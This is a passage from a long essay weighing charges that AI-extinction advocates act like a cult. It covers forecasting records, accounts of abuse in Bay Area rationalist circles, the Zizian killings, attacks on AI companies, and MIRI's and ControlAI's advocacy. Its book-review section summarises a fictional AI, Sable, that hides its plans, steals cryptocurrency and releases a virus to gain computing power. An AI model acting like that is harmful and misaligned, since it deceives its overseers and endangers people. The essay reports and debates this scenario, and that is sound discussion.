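Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry's claims, argues in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that people who said human-level AI was imminent made governments covet the technology and drew attention away from the harm AI was already doing. He warns that their mistaken timing may lead to a "boy-who-cried wolf situation when true AGI does arrive". He objects to the exaggeration but doesn't deny that such AI will come.

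The best evidence about crying wolf comes from tornadoes. About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, meaning that no tornado touches down in the warned area while the warning is in force. For a long time researchers found little evidence that false alarms about tornadoes, hurricanes or floods did any harm. Then the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared tornado casualties across the United States from 1986 to 2004. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* they reported that, other things being equal, tornadoes killed and injured more people in places where a higher share of warnings were false alarms. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share raised expected deaths by 12% to 29%.

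They counted casualties and did not observe what people did when they heard a siren. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues came closer to observing this in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, by interviewing people within a month of a real warning. Residents of counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken shelter. But the actual false alarm rate did not predict how many false alarms people thought there were, and people disagreed widely about what counted as one. Residents may pick up local habits without counting false alarms, or the counties may differ in some way the researchers did not measure. Lim, Liu and Egnoto surveyed 4,162 people in the Southeast and concluded in *Cry Wolf Effect?* that concern about a complacent public "may be overblown".

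So false alarms probably do some damage in some places, and nobody knows how much. These figures can't be applied directly to AI. A tornado warning expires within the hour, and people can look outside to see whether it was right. Most warnings about AI have no expiry date, so there is no point at which they clearly become false alarms. Sheltering for twenty minutes also takes little effort, while a pause in AI development could require large sacrifices, and people may need more confidence in a warning before they accept those. Finally, tornadoes hit somebody regularly, so people who have sheltered unnecessarily several times have still seen wrecked houses on the news, but no one has seen AI cause the catastrophe they are being warned about.

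The confusion over what counts as a false alarm also affects AI forecasts. When AI 2027's forecast was revised to later dates, reporters treated the change as a failed prophecy, though 2027 had not yet begun. People who lump all "doomers" together will blame all of them for one person's mistake.

### *When Prophecy Fails*

Critics who call AI risk a cult can draw on *When Prophecy Fails* (1956) to explain advocates who are "undeterred" by a setback. The book, by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, describes a small group around Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago. She said that beings from another planet had told her a flood would destroy much of the country on 21 December 1954, and that a flying saucer would rescue the faithful. The researchers and their assistants joined the group under false pretences. By their account, believers who had avoided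 publicity began seeking converts when the flood did not come. Festinger explained this by "cognitive dissonance", the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs. A person who has given up a job for a prophecy finds it painful to admit the mistake, and winning new believers makes the prophecy seem truer.

In 2025 Thomas Kelly published a study of Festinger's newly unsealed papers that contradicts much of this. He found that the group had been trying to win converts well before December, and that most members gave up the belief soon after the flood failed to arrive. He also found that the researchers had interfered heavily. Riecken posed as a spiritual authority and later admitted that he had helped bring about the climax of the story. Kelly concluded that the book's central claims were false and that its authors knew it. Some believers did persist, including Martin, who led a spiritual group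 under another name for decades. But the case no longer supports a rule that failed prophecy makes believers more fervent. A 1962 study had already failed to find the same effect among about a hundred people who had spent six weeks in shelters waiting for nuclear war. They kept their faith but did not seek converts.

The comparison with AI would be weak even if the original account were true. Martin's followers saw their prediction plainly fail at a known hour, while people who worry about AI had seen a disappointing product launch, which most of them took as a reason to push their dates back a little. The old story does describe the temptation well, because somebody who has left a career to work on AI risk has a strong motive to read every delay as a reprieve and every advance as confirmation. Outsiders are right to check whether this is happening.

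### What a missed forecast should cost

The more likely a forecaster said an event was, the more its failure to happen should add to the prediction charge.

Suppose a reader thinks a forecaster is equally likely to be reliable or unreliable. He assumes that when forecasters name a date, reliable ones are wrong 30% of the time and unreliable ones 80% of the time. If the forecaster names a date and nothing happens, his estimate of the probability that she is reliable should fall from 50% to about 27% (odds of 3 to 8). After a second miss on a separate question, it should fall to about 12% (9 to 64). This is the strongest form of the charge based on failed predictions, and the reader would be sensible to stop taking her dates seriously.

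Now suppose she gave the event only a 20% chance of happening by that date, a sceptic gave it 1%, and the reader trusted both equally at first. Her estimate implies an 80% chance that the event doesn't happen by then, and the sceptic's implies 99%. If it doesn't happen, the odds favouring her estimate over the sceptic's become 80 to 99, so the reader's trust in hers falls only from 50% to about 45%.

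| What she forecast | Trust after one miss | After two misses | After one hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It will happen by this date" | 27% | 12% | 78% |
| "There is a 20% chance by this date" | 45% | 40% | 95% |

Five misses of the second kind would do as much damage as one of the first, but only if the misses were separate. Someone who gives one event a 20% chance in each of five years, and is wrong about a single underlying fact, has made closer to one mistake than five.

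*AI 2027* was nearer to the second kind of forecast than its title suggested, but the November update put more credibility at risk. Suppose the update gives a 50% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028, and a sceptic gives 5%. If 2028 arrives without such AI, a reader who trusted both equally should lower his trust in the update from 50% to about 34%.

An unbroken record of failed extinction forecasts is weaker evidence against such forecasts than it looks, because nobody survives to record one that comes true. Suppose somebody on each of a thousand inhabited planets names a date for extinction, and half of these forecasts come true. Historians on the 500 surviving planets would all find that their own planet's forecast was wrong, just as they would if every forecast had failed.

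The record of failed doomsday predictions is still some evidence, even though nobody would be left to record a correct prediction of extinction. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner facing a firing squad of expert marksmen who all miss. The prisoner could never have observed his own death, but he would be right to suspect that they did not mean to hit him. Philosophers disagree about how far the same reasoning applies to a species that has survived so long. The selection effect also does not excuse failed forecasts of disasters that would have left survivors, such as Paul Ehrlich's 1968 prediction that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s.

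Critics can fairly reply that if survivors can never count a failed prediction of doom against the forecaster, her record also gives them no reason to believe her, however good her excuse. The same objection applies to undated warnings. Stuart Russell told Lovely that the case for concern "isn't about imminence". That is true of the argument, but it also means that no year without a catastrophe can refute him.

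The remedy is to make forecasts that people can check within their lifetimes. *AI 2027* makes many of these, so readers can see that its forecasts were too high for programming tests and too low for revenue. Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027 without saying exactly what would count. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, by a researcher at the safety organisation Redwood Research, gives the company some credit for making a prediction at all, restates the prediction so that events can prove it wrong, and explains why it will probably fail.

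Successes of this kind justify only limited trust. They show that a team understands how fast AI improves, but not whether a superhuman AI would turn on people, and revenue figures are almost no evidence on that question. The November forecast also applies only if there is no "substantial deliberate slowdown". That condition is reasonable, since the forecasters are campaigning for a slowdown, but they would need to say before the end of 2027 what would qualify as one for a missed forecast to count against them.

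## 2025 and 2026: breakaway groups, accounts of abuse and violence become news

The charge that the group behaves like a cult is about how its members treat one another, which can't be judged from a forecaster's record. The most detailed evidence of that treatment comes from two former insiders who published accounts in October 2021.

Zoe Curzi had belonged to Leverage Research, a Bay Area organisation that hoped to improve the world by first working out how the human mind works. Its staff practised "debugging", long sessions in which a trainer probed someone's beliefs and fears. Curzi wrote that trainers did this to people they lived with or whose funding they decided, and that nobody debugged their own superiors. A supervisor told her that the founder, Geoff Anders, was probably the best philosopher who had ever lived. Some members came to fear that colleagues had planted demons in their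 minds. Ozy Brennan, who later interviewed several members for Asterisk, reports that "demons" began as a metaphor for mental habits that pass between people through tiny facial expressions, and that many researchers gradually came to take it literally.

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, responded within days with *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021). She wrote that most of what people found shocking about Leverage had also happened around MIRI and the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a charity that teaches workshops on clear thinking and belonged to the same social circle. In October 2017 she had a psychotic break, which involved psychedelic drugs and put her in hospital. She believed that she had destroyed parts of the world with demonic powers. She knew of at least three other people in the circle who had spent time in psychiatric institutions.

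Taylor linked her illness to how people at MIRI worked and talked. As its leaders came to think that human-level AI might be close, MIRI told researchers not to ask one another what they were working on. People discouraged her from publishing an estimate of when such AI would arrive, because discussing the question might bring it sooner. She wrote that after more than a year of hearing that a blog post could help destroy the world, it was hardly surprising that she came to think her own mental movements could too. But she rejected "cult" as the main complaint. She thought ordinary companies often did similar damage, and she did not regret choosing MIRI over Google.

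Her former colleagues mostly disputed the comparison with Leverage. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, wrote that he believed she was truthfully reporting what she remembered. A former employee of both MIRI and CFAR was confident that the harm Leverage had done was more widespread and of a different kind. Another commenter guessed that a typical American who watched both groups would be at least ten times more horrified by Leverage's psychology team in its worst years. Someone who had worked at CFAR said his ties to friends and family outside the community had grown stronger while he was there.

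Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist, disputed the cause, replying that most, and perhaps all, of the people who became psychotic belonged to two breakaway circles that recruited from MIRI's and CFAR's social network. He said one circle encouraged people to "jailbreak" themselves from a corrupt society through gruelling conversations and psychedelics. He admitted that he lacked hard evidence for all of this. In a follow-up, *Occupational Infohazards* (2021), Taylor reported that her post's score, set by LessWrong readers' votes, fell from above 200 to 61 after Alexander commented, while his comment reached 382.

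The two explanations are compatible, since an anxious and secretive workplace could leave people more vulnerable to drugs and a persuasive friend. The votes are harder to interpret. LessWrong hosted a damaging critic, as it had with Karnofsky, and dozens of insiders argued with her in public. But its readers also quickly sided with a popular writer whose claims about the accuser's friends were partly unproven.

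Anders had already broken up the original Leverage by then, and one former member credited him with stopping when he realised he was out of his depth. Taylor corrected her post as replies came in, adding, for example, that people around CFAR generally accepted those who did not want to remake themselves. In early 2023, *Time* reported women's complaints of sexual harassment and abuse in effective altruism, and Bloomberg reported similar complaints from the rationalist community.

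### The Zizians

One of Alexander's two circles became national news in 2025. Outsiders call its members Zizians, after Ziz LaSota, whom the authorities describe as their apparent leader. They do not use the name themselves, and they deny having a leader or being a group.

LaSota, a computer engineering graduate, moved to the Bay Area to join the effective altruists and rationalists. In 2017 she began recruiting people to live on boats, including an old tugboat they sailed down from Alaska. CFAR's co-founder Anna Salamon tried to keep her out of one of its programmes, but a committee overruled Salamon. After more staff raised concerns, CFAR stopped inviting LaSota to events. She and her friends had meanwhile decided that MIRI and CFAR were corrupt, discriminated against trans women and ignored the suffering of animals. In 2019 several of them protested in masks at a CFAR event, and police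 sent a SWAT team and arrested them.

The boats proved too hard to maintain, and some of the group moved into trailers and box trucks on land in Vallejo, California, that belonged to a man named Curtis Lind. He later sued them for unpaid rent. Six people have since died in four incidents:

- In November 2022 attackers stabbed Lind, then 80, dozens of times and left a sword through his body. He survived and shot two of them, killing Emma Borhanian. As Courthouse News' *Judge confirms trial date for ‘Zizian cult' murder case* (2025) reports, two of Borhanian's friends face trial for the attack and for her death. California law can hold people responsible for a death that their own crime brings about.
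- On 31 December 2022 Richard and Rita Zajko died of gunshot wounds at their home in Pennsylvania. In June 2026 prosecutors charged their daughter, Michelle, with murdering them. She had earlier denied any role, and suggested in a court filing that her father might have killed her mother and then himself.
- On 17 January 2025 someone stabbed Lind to death. Prosecutors accuse Maximilian Snyder, a 22-year-old computer scientist, of lying in wait for him to stop him from testifying about the first attack, according to Open Vallejo (2025).
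- Three days later David Maland, a US Border Patrol agent, stopped a car in Vermont. Prosecutors say that the driver, Teresa Youngblut, opened fire. Maland died, and so did Youngblut's companion, Ophelia Bauckholt. Youngblut has pleaded not guilty and could face the death penalty.

In February 2025 police in Maryland arrested LaSota, Michelle Zajko and Daniel Blank after a landowner found them living in box trucks. WHYY's *A year after border agent’s killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges* (2026) lists the Maryland charges against them, which concern guns, LSD and trespassing rather than any death. Scolforo and Whittle reported in *‘Zizian’ cult member marked by beliefs about veganism, animal rights, gender identity* (2026) that one of the three left jail on bail in February 2026.

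Courts have tested little of this so far. The trial over the first attack on Lind should start in January 2027. In July 2026 Youngblut's lawyers questioned whether the officers had described the shooting accurately (Keays, 2026, *‘Substantial concerns’*). In September, at her first hearing in more than a year, the judge complained about how slowly the two sides were exchanging evidence (Keays, 2026, *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’*). In November Fenton (2026, *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution*) reported that LaSota would defend herself against a federal gun charge.

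The group's ideas came partly from the community it had left. Yudkowsky had developed a theory of rational choice, timeless decision theory, for agents whose behaviour other people can predict. Such an agent has reason to refuse blackmail, because a blackmailer who foresees the refusal gains nothing by making the threat. Brennan says the Zizians turned this into a rule to always escalate when threatened, and that they argued for it seriously for years before any violence.

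The rule of always fighting threats fails in most real disputes because it deters only opponents who know about it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a person suffers 10 units of harm by giving in to a threat and 1,000 by fighting. Always fighting leaves her better off only if it prevents more than 99% of the threats she would otherwise face. A landlord might learn that she follows this rule, but a police officer who stops a stranger's car doesn't know the driver's rule, so it can't deter him.

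Other parts of the group's doctrine did not come from the community, such as the belief that each half of the brain can have its own gender and values. Members also tried to put one half of the brain to sleep at a time, which in effect deprived them of sleep. The group's causes included veganism and anarchism as well as worry about AI. None of the killings, as prosecutors describe them, was an attempt to stop anyone from building AI.

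Snyder's case fits the usual picture of a cult least well. He had read LaSota's blog but never met her, according to the writer Ian Leslie. If he is guilty, he acted without anyone controlling his sleep, money or friendships. After his arrest he dictated to reporters a statement addressed to Yudkowsky, describing himself as a former follower. Yudkowsky declined to read it, saying that "audience should not be a reward for crime".

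### Why one community produced several such groups

Leslie accepts that most rationalists are appalled by the Zizians, but he doesn't think the case is a complete anomaly. He relies on an August 2025 article in *Asterisk* in which Brennan counted perhaps half a dozen rationalist groups with very strange beliefs. Some of these groups did no harm beyond holding bad opinions.

Brennan, a rationalist, interviewed ten people connected with such groups, including former partners and former clients. Brennan's closeness to them is a reason for some caution, but it also led them to answer more frankly than they would have answered an outsider.

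Brennan first blames the community's advertising. Yudkowsky's early essays, known as the Sequences, seem to promise an art of thinking that will make readers brilliant, happy and important to humanity's future. No such art exists, and some disappointed readers look for a person who claims to have it. The promise appeals most to people with serious problems. Many members of the worst groups were mentally ill, out of work or, for some trans members, cut off by their families. They were also the least able to leave.

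Rationalists also admire people who act on their conclusions, even when the conclusions are odd. Many academics who study abusive groups think that the beliefs are an excuse and that members are actually controlled through isolation, threats and lack of sleep. Most of Brennan's interviewees insisted that in their groups the beliefs came first. Taylor, whom Brennan quotes, said that rationalists who distrust experts often still hand their thinking over to others, "but not to the typical authorities".

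The fear of extinction adds pressure. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone, but lacks the skills to work on the problem, may join any project that offers to help. If she believes that only her procrastination keeps her from saving the world, ten hours of debugging can seem worthwhile. One interviewee said that such high stakes make small things look very big and big things look about the same size, so a gunfight with the police feels like an argument over who washed the dishes.

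Asked about daily life, a member of one troubled group remembered tense ten-hour conversations about whether eating the last chip signalled an intention to let down one's comrades. Members of Benton House, an early group house set up to recruit talented young rationalists, remembered learning to drive, getting a first programming job and once scrambling about thirty eggs in a wok. There was a similar difference within Leverage, where teams with an outside goal, such as launching a cryptocurrency, stayed saner than those that mostly studied one another.

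The members of Benton House held the same beliefs about AI. Mike Blume arrived there depressed and unemployed, and used to get himself out of bed by thinking that the future of the universe depended on it. He now works as a programmer and gives money to AI safety and global health. So believing that AI is dangerous does not by itself make a group abusive, though it can give an abusive group great power over people.

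Isolation made things worse, and the wider community sometimes contributed to it. Leverage's researchers lived, worked and dated together. Other rationalists disapproved of Leverage so openly that its members had to defend it at parties, so they went to fewer of them. Brennan advises people to stay friends with anyone whose group is going wrong, and not to attack the group. Other advice is to keep work, housing and therapy separate, and to treat some acts, such as murder, as forbidden however good the argument for them seems.

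Ten interviews cannot show that rationalists produce more such groups than other people do. One interviewee suspected that they are only "more interestingly dysfunctional". Prosecutors have charged five people with murder in the Zizian cases. Americans commit roughly five or six killings a year per 100,000 people, so over four years an average group of 5,000 would account for about one killing, and an average group of 50,000 for about eleven. Nobody knows which size is closer to the rationalist community's, because nobody has defined who counts as a member. The five cases are also closer to one event than to five, since nearly all the accused knew one another or had read the same blog.

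Brennan has also proposed a simpler explanation, from the sociology of religion. People who distrust authority and enjoy secret knowledge are drawn to ideas that respectable opinion rejects, whether or not those ideas are correct. By this account, a community that took AI risk seriously when hardly anyone else did would have attracted many such people, and some would have ended up in strange groups even if everything the community believed about AI was true.

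### The Secular Solstice

Critics often cite the Secular Solstice, which rationalists in Berkeley held again in December 2025, as an example of religious behaviour. Raymond Arnold, who now works on LessWrong, started the tradition in New York in 2011. The audience sings and listens to speeches as the room gets darker. At the darkest point someone usually speaks about death, loss or the chance that humanity will not survive. Then the lights return and the songs become more hopeful.

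Organisers say it gives people without a religion something like what others get from Christmas. It lets them face frightening facts together and celebrate what human effort has achieved against cold, hunger and disease. Arnold anticipated the obvious objection in a 2011 LessWrong essay on the value "(and danger)" of ritual.

The Solstice is a ritual, as critics say. But the usual checklists of cult features are about control, and an evening of songs that people can skip doesn't control them. Humanist funerals and Remembrance Day services include rituals too. A better objection is that singing about extinction by AI with one's closest friends every winter may make it harder to give up a forecast that people should be ready to revise. No one seems to have studied whether it does.

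### Threats and an attack

Stop AI, the protest group with the "AI WILL KILL US ALL" poster, blocks the entrances of AI companies and accepts arrest for it. On 21 November 2025, OpenAI told employees in San Francisco to stay inside after a reported threat from a former member of the group. Stop AI said the man, one of its founders, had assaulted another member who refused to give him access to the group's money. His statements at the time made members fear that he would get a weapon and attack people at AI companies. They expelled him, called the police and warned the companies.

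Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw an incendiary device at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. It set fire to an outside gate but hurt nobody. About an hour later, police arrested a 20-year-old man at OpenAI's headquarters and said he had been threatening to burn the building down. Federal prosecutors said he was carrying a document about human extinction from AI that included the names and addresses of AI executives and investors.

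PauseAI, which campaigns for an international halt to the most advanced AI work and requires its protesters to obey the law, condemned the attack. It banned the accused man, who had posted on its public chat server. Altman asked everyone to tone down the rhetoric about AI, and others in the industry more directly blamed people who predict extinction.

The complaint has some logic. If a company is about to kill everyone and lawful protest has failed, attacking it can look like self-defence. A message that reaches a hundred million people will reach some who are unstable. If it moved one person in a million to violence, a rate invented here for illustration, there would be a hundred attackers. No one can tell from two incidents what the real rate is, or what these men would have done if they had never heard of AI risk.

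Yudkowsky's usual answer is that violence by individuals would fail. An attack on one company would not stop its rivals, and it would repel the public and the governments whose support a treaty would need. That seems correct, but because the argument depends on consequences, a desperate person can persuade himself that his own case is the exception. Brennan's flat prohibition is safer because it applies no matter what someone expects an attack to achieve.

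Campaigners against abortion and campaigners for animals have faced the same complaint after people who shared their views carried out attacks. Few would conclude that either group should stop campaigning, or that the attacks settle whether its cause is right. But speakers have some control over the risk. Telling an audience that a named executive is about to murder their children, and that nothing lawful can stop him, is more dangerous than giving the same odds of extinction and naming a bill to support.

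### How far the label fits

Spencer Greenberg, who hosts the Clearer Thinking podcast, suggests that people associate five to ten traits with cults and start to call a group "cult-y" once it shows three or four. That would explain much of the disagreement about rationalists and effective altruists, because they clearly show some of the traits. They have unusual beliefs, a revered early writer, a private vocabulary and a mission to save the world, and most of them joined as young, well-educated adults. Barker associates these same traits, none of which is necessarily harmful, with new religious movements.

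The wider movement fits the features that researchers who study cults consider dangerous much less well. Members constantly criticise Yudkowsky, often on the website he founded. Nobody controls the time or money of the many people who read the blogs, hold ordinary jobs and perhaps give a tenth of their income to charity. Critics can lose votes and invitations, but they are free to leave.

The cult charge was a closer fit for the small Bay Area circle that Taylor described, where the same people could provide a member's job, home, friends and therapy. Taylor recalled Salamon objecting that someone was causing a colleague to "downvote Eliezer in his head", and took this as a demand for a common leader. Salamon later said that she had been worried about bias. By Curzi's account, Leverage had most of the dangerous features, including debugging that superiors did only to their subordinates. The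 Zizians are harder to judge, because Brennan could find no former members to ask.

This is a reason to discount agreement inside the Bay Area circle, but it doesn't count against Hinton, Bengio or other outsiders. Taylor remembered an AI conference in early 2017 where a prominent researcher was persuading people that human-level AI would arrive in 5 to 15 years. When she doubted that it was coming soon, someone told her that she must think she was better than Yudkowsky at judging how to reason. The forecast looks much stronger now than it did then, but colleagues who accepted it under that sort of pressure added no evidence for it.

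## 2024 to spring 2026: advocates change their words and their messengers

In 2017 people around MIRI discouraged Jessica Taylor from publishing an estimate of when human-level AI would arrive, in case the discussion made it arrive sooner. By 2024 the institute's top priority was to get the public talking about the subject. Staff explained in MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) that they had grown more pessimistic about anyone solving the alignment problem in time and, relatively speaking, more hopeful that governments might agree to halt the most advanced AI work for a very long time.

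Other advocates chose milder words, visited lawmakers one at a time, collected signatures from people who agree on little else, or paid YouTubers to explain the danger. Each choice made some of the four charges easier to bring and others harder.

### Saying it bluntly

In May 2024 MIRI published its communications strategy, which aimed to persuade the major powers to shut down the development of frontier AI, the most advanced systems, worldwide. Lawmakers normally compromise, but MIRI thought a compromise on this subject would save nobody, so it wanted to convince them that superhuman systems with the wrong goals "will kill everyone, including their children". In the meantime it asked governments and companies to build an "off-switch", meaning the rules and technical controls they would need if they later decided to stop.

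Several people had told MIRI's communications manager to be more diplomatic and to build up credibility rather than risk it by being weird, much as Peter Hurford had advised in 2014. MIRI declined, saying that plenty of other organisations were already being diplomatic and that many of their staff agreed with MIRI in private but softened the message in public. It also thought that audiences no longer responded to political manoeuvring, and that mild language would never produce a measure as drastic as a worldwide halt. It accepted that some people would dismiss it or stop inviting it.

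The strategy also partly answered the complaint that MIRI's supporters revere one man. MIRI said it was not trying to increase Yudkowsky's fame, "quite the opposite", and hoped to find another spokesperson. But its largest project of the following year was a book he co-wrote.

In the summer of 2025, his co-author, Nate Soares, urged other advocates to speak just as bluntly. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares argued that listeners tend to dismiss a speaker who seems ashamed of thinking AI will kill everyone, and to take the same belief more seriously from one who treats it as an obvious threat. He described a dinner with an elected official at which he had encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest concern they raised was that future AIs might help Iranians make nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence might wipe humanity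 "completely off the map", and that this could start within three years.

A friend of Soares who had helped draft the California bill that Newsom vetoed thought a slightly weaker version might have passed. Soares thought the bill was already so weak that nobody could tell what it was for. He quoted Ted Cruz and JD Vance, who had discussed AI as though it were an ordinary young industry, talking about losing to China and about rules that protect established companies. He asked why the bill's supporters were requesting annual reports if they really believed that everyone might die. He conceded that the episode fitted both his view and his friend's.

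He considered the advance praise for the book better evidence. He and Yudkowsky had approached about seven national security professionals, of whom five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. People they reached through distant acquaintances, such as the economist Ben Bernanke, mostly responded well too. But most people who work in AI and most elected officials declined to comment, and none of the members of Congress who praised the book in private would do so publicly. The endorsements impressed Soares's friend, who was still unsure whether boldness would have saved the bill. The endorsements are decent evidence that respectable people will listen to a blunt message, but endorsing a book is much easier than voting for a treaty.

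Some readers of Soares's essay doubted the advice. One agreed that speakers shouldn't seem ashamed, but thought it was a mistake to treat a belief as obvious when the audience doesn't find it obvious. Soares partly allowed for this. He used "courage" to mean what people say rather than how they say it, and he acknowledged that speakers who seem arrogant can cause a backlash.

### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

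The book came out on 16 September 2025. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that companies train AI systems rather than designing them piece by piece, so nobody can choose exactly what a system will want. They compare training to evolution, which selected humans for having children but produced a species that invented contraception. By the same logic, they argue, an AI trained to please its users might come to want something its makers would never have guessed, and a superintelligence would pursue it at everyone else's expense. They call for a treaty to halt AI progress, with inspections of large collections of chips and, as a last resort, military strikes on countries that refuse to stop.

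The book's title was risky. A commenter on the LessWrong post *New endorsements for If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* said the title makes a reader want to "find out if this is insane crank horseshit", and that praise from well-known people is one of the quickest ways to do so.

The book reached seventh place on the *New York Times* list for combined print and electronic non-fiction, and eighth for hardcovers, according to the LessWrong post *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list*. These rankings are weaker evidence of public interest than they seem, because pre-orders count towards the first week's sales and Soares had asked sympathisers to pre-order so that the book would make the list. MIRI (2026) later told supporters that without their help the book might never have made it, and asked them to do the same for *The AI Doc*, a documentary released in March 2026.

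Reviewers disagreed sharply about the book. In the *New York Times*, Stephen Marche compared it to a Scientology manual. Tom Whipple of *The Times* found its claims credible and hoped they were wrong, and the *Guardian*'s reviewer thought anyone who cares about the future should read it. Steven Levy wrote in *Wired* that the scenarios felt too bizarre to be true, but he couldn't be sure they were wrong. Adam Becker wrote in *The Atlantic* that its authors had no scientific case, but he rejected the charge about their motives, saying they were "not grifters. They are just wrong".

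The criticism that should trouble Yudkowsky and Soares most came from Clara Collier, who complained in *Asterisk* that they persistently failed to update their beliefs. Yudkowsky had once expected another kind of AI to reach human level before the neural networks that now dominate the field, and Collier found no explanation of why he still held the same conclusion. He could have reached it from different premises, but he should explain how.

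MIRI (2025) told donors that producing and promoting the book had cost far more than it earned, in a year when the institute spent about $7.1 million. The loss counts against the accusation that the book was written to sell fear for profit, though a loss-making book can still attract donations.

The book's influence is hard to measure. MIRI said that millions of people had watched interviews with Soares and Yudkowsky, and that several members of Congress said the book had a valuable effect on their thinking. It also admitted that it was too early to assess the impact confidently, and it still hoped to hire someone to measure which arguments and messages were working. A Substack account in the name of the man accused of attacking Sam Altman's house had posted about the book, but nobody has shown that reading it led to the attack.

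### The moderates' answer

In *Book Review* (Alexander, 2025), written just before the book's release, Scott Alexander described the disagreement from the other side. He calls himself a "boring moderate" and puts the odds of doom below 25%. Most people in AI safety, he wrote, are uncertain and see a "5 or 15 or 30 percent" chance of catastrophe. They want to keep companies honest, help the more responsible ones stay competitive and pay for research, so that everyone is better prepared when the danger becomes clearer. MIRI considers this as inadequate as wearing a hard hat against an asteroid.

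Alexander noticed that each side believes its own message and also thinks it is better public relations. Moderates expect cautious language to keep them on good terms with universities, companies and governments, while MIRI expects the public to be sick of it.

Alexander thought the book was good enough to recommend to newcomers, but he disliked its central story. In it, an AI called Sable smuggles its plans into a consumer product, steals cryptocurrency and releases a virus that gives people an average of twelve cancers each. Humanity then gives it enormous computing power to look for cures. Alexander objected that each twist gives readers another chance to decide the story sounds crazy. He preferred the duller plot of *AI 2027*, which he had helped to write, where companies hand control to an AI because it is profitable.

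He also wished they had said less about military strikes, since hostile critics love to quote those passages. He would have written only that the treaty follows standard arms-control practice. That would be shrewder, but people deciding whether to support a treaty should know that enforcing it could mean military strikes.

In a January 2026 essay, "The Adolescence of Technology", Dario Amodei blamed blunter advocates for the backlash against AI safety. He warned against thinking about AI risk in a quasi-religious way and argued that some of the least sensible advocates had dominated the debate in 2023 and 2024. They had used language reminiscent of religion or science fiction, he said, and demanded extreme measures that the evidence did not justify. Defenders of Yudkowsky and Soares called this a caricature.

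Amodei is not neutral, since the extreme measure MIRI wants would end his company's main business. His argument still has some merit, because Marc Andreessen based his 2023 accusation of a cult partly on Yudkowsky's talk of airstrikes. But people were joking about the "rapture of the nerds" before anyone demanded a ban, and the backlash in Washington had other causes too. Nobody knows how many critics would have been friendlier if the language had been milder.

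### One warning, two versions

Suppose that two advocates each have half a minute with a stranger. The blunt one might put it like this:

> If any company uses today's methods to build an AI much smarter than people, it will kill everyone on Earth, your children included. Governments have to shut this work down everywhere, now.

And the moderate like this:

> Companies are trying to build AI that can outthink people, and nobody can yet reliably check what such a system is aiming at. I think the chance of a catastrophe is about 15%. The law should require companies to let outsiders test their strongest models before release.

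The first version invites the belief charge because it combines universal death, certainty and a demand to change everything at once. It is also more exposed to the prediction charge, although it names no date. Suppose someone equally trusts two forecasters, one who puts the chance that superintelligence would kill everyone at 95% and one who puts it at 15%. If superintelligence arrives and everybody lives, her trust in the first forecaster should fall from 50% to about 6%. Until then, a year without disaster is no evidence against the blunt advocate, which sceptics reasonably find suspicious.

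Critics can accuse moderate advocates of self-interest more easily than they can accuse advocates who want to close the whole industry. Large companies can afford outside tests better than start-ups can, so Andreessen's bootleggers might also ask for a law requiring them. Demanding that the industry close is a poor way to advertise it, though a critic could still call the demand a bid for power.

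Neither version is about how the speaker's friends treat one another, so the charge against the group should be unaffected. The speaker's sincerity does matter. If the moderate actually thinks the odds are 95%, she has one doctrine for insiders and another for the public, as critics expect of a sect. MIRI claims that many people in policy organisations are in this position. Alexander's account suggests that most moderates mean what they say, so it would be dishonest for them to copy MIRI's certainty.

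### Briefing lawmakers

ControlAI, a British non-profit, tried to deliver a frightening message in a respectable manner. In late 2024, with no contacts inside the UK's parliaments, it began systematically briefing their members and asking each one to support a short statement. The statement noted that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads had called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. It said that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, praised specialised AI for its benefits, and asked for binding regulation of the most powerful systems.

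Leticia García Martínez, who led the work, writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that the first politicians and staffers to see the draft all told her nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction". She kept the word, and more than 100 lawmakers had signed by February 2026.

The first ten or so supporters took the most work, because each was taking a risk alone. Support then grew steadily with the number of briefings until 40 or 50 lawmakers had signed. At that point supporters began introducing their colleagues, and the campaign grew faster. In May 2025, ControlAI's *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* reported a success rate of one in three. By March 2026, ControlAI (2026) reported that about half of the British lawmakers it briefed went on to support the campaign. It had also briefed 279 lawmakers across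 several countries and more than 90 congressional offices in the United States.

Most of García Martínez's advice is about how to behave. She recommends telling every party the same thing, saying how sure one is of each claim, and admitting when a question is outside one's expertise. She thinks a confident performance makes lawmakers suspicious because so many people are trying to influence them. She learned to bring up practical steps early after a parliamentarian interrupted her to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" She now also mentions wearing a suit, after a reader of her earlier advice told her she should have. Clothing also comes up in Maciej Cegłowski's example of visitors in robes and in Alexander's remark that one MIRI associate can't be talked out of a sparkly top hat.

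Signatories endorse binding regulation and say that superintelligence threatens security, but the statement only reports what experts have said about extinction and does not mention the prohibition on superintelligence that ControlAI wants. The former MP Luciana Berger, now a member of the House of Lords, became the campaign's leading voice there. In *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, she told Ahmed (2026) that success would include "serious and significant investment" in Britain's own AI capabilities. Such investment is compatible with a ban on superintelligence, but most people wouldn't expect a campaign to stop superintelligence to seek it.

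Many people signed because colleagues already had, as with Hendrycks's list of scientists in 2023, so these signatures are not independent judgements either. They still help answer the group charge, because the signers include Conservative and Labour politicians who have no connection to Berkeley group houses and who put their reputations at some risk.

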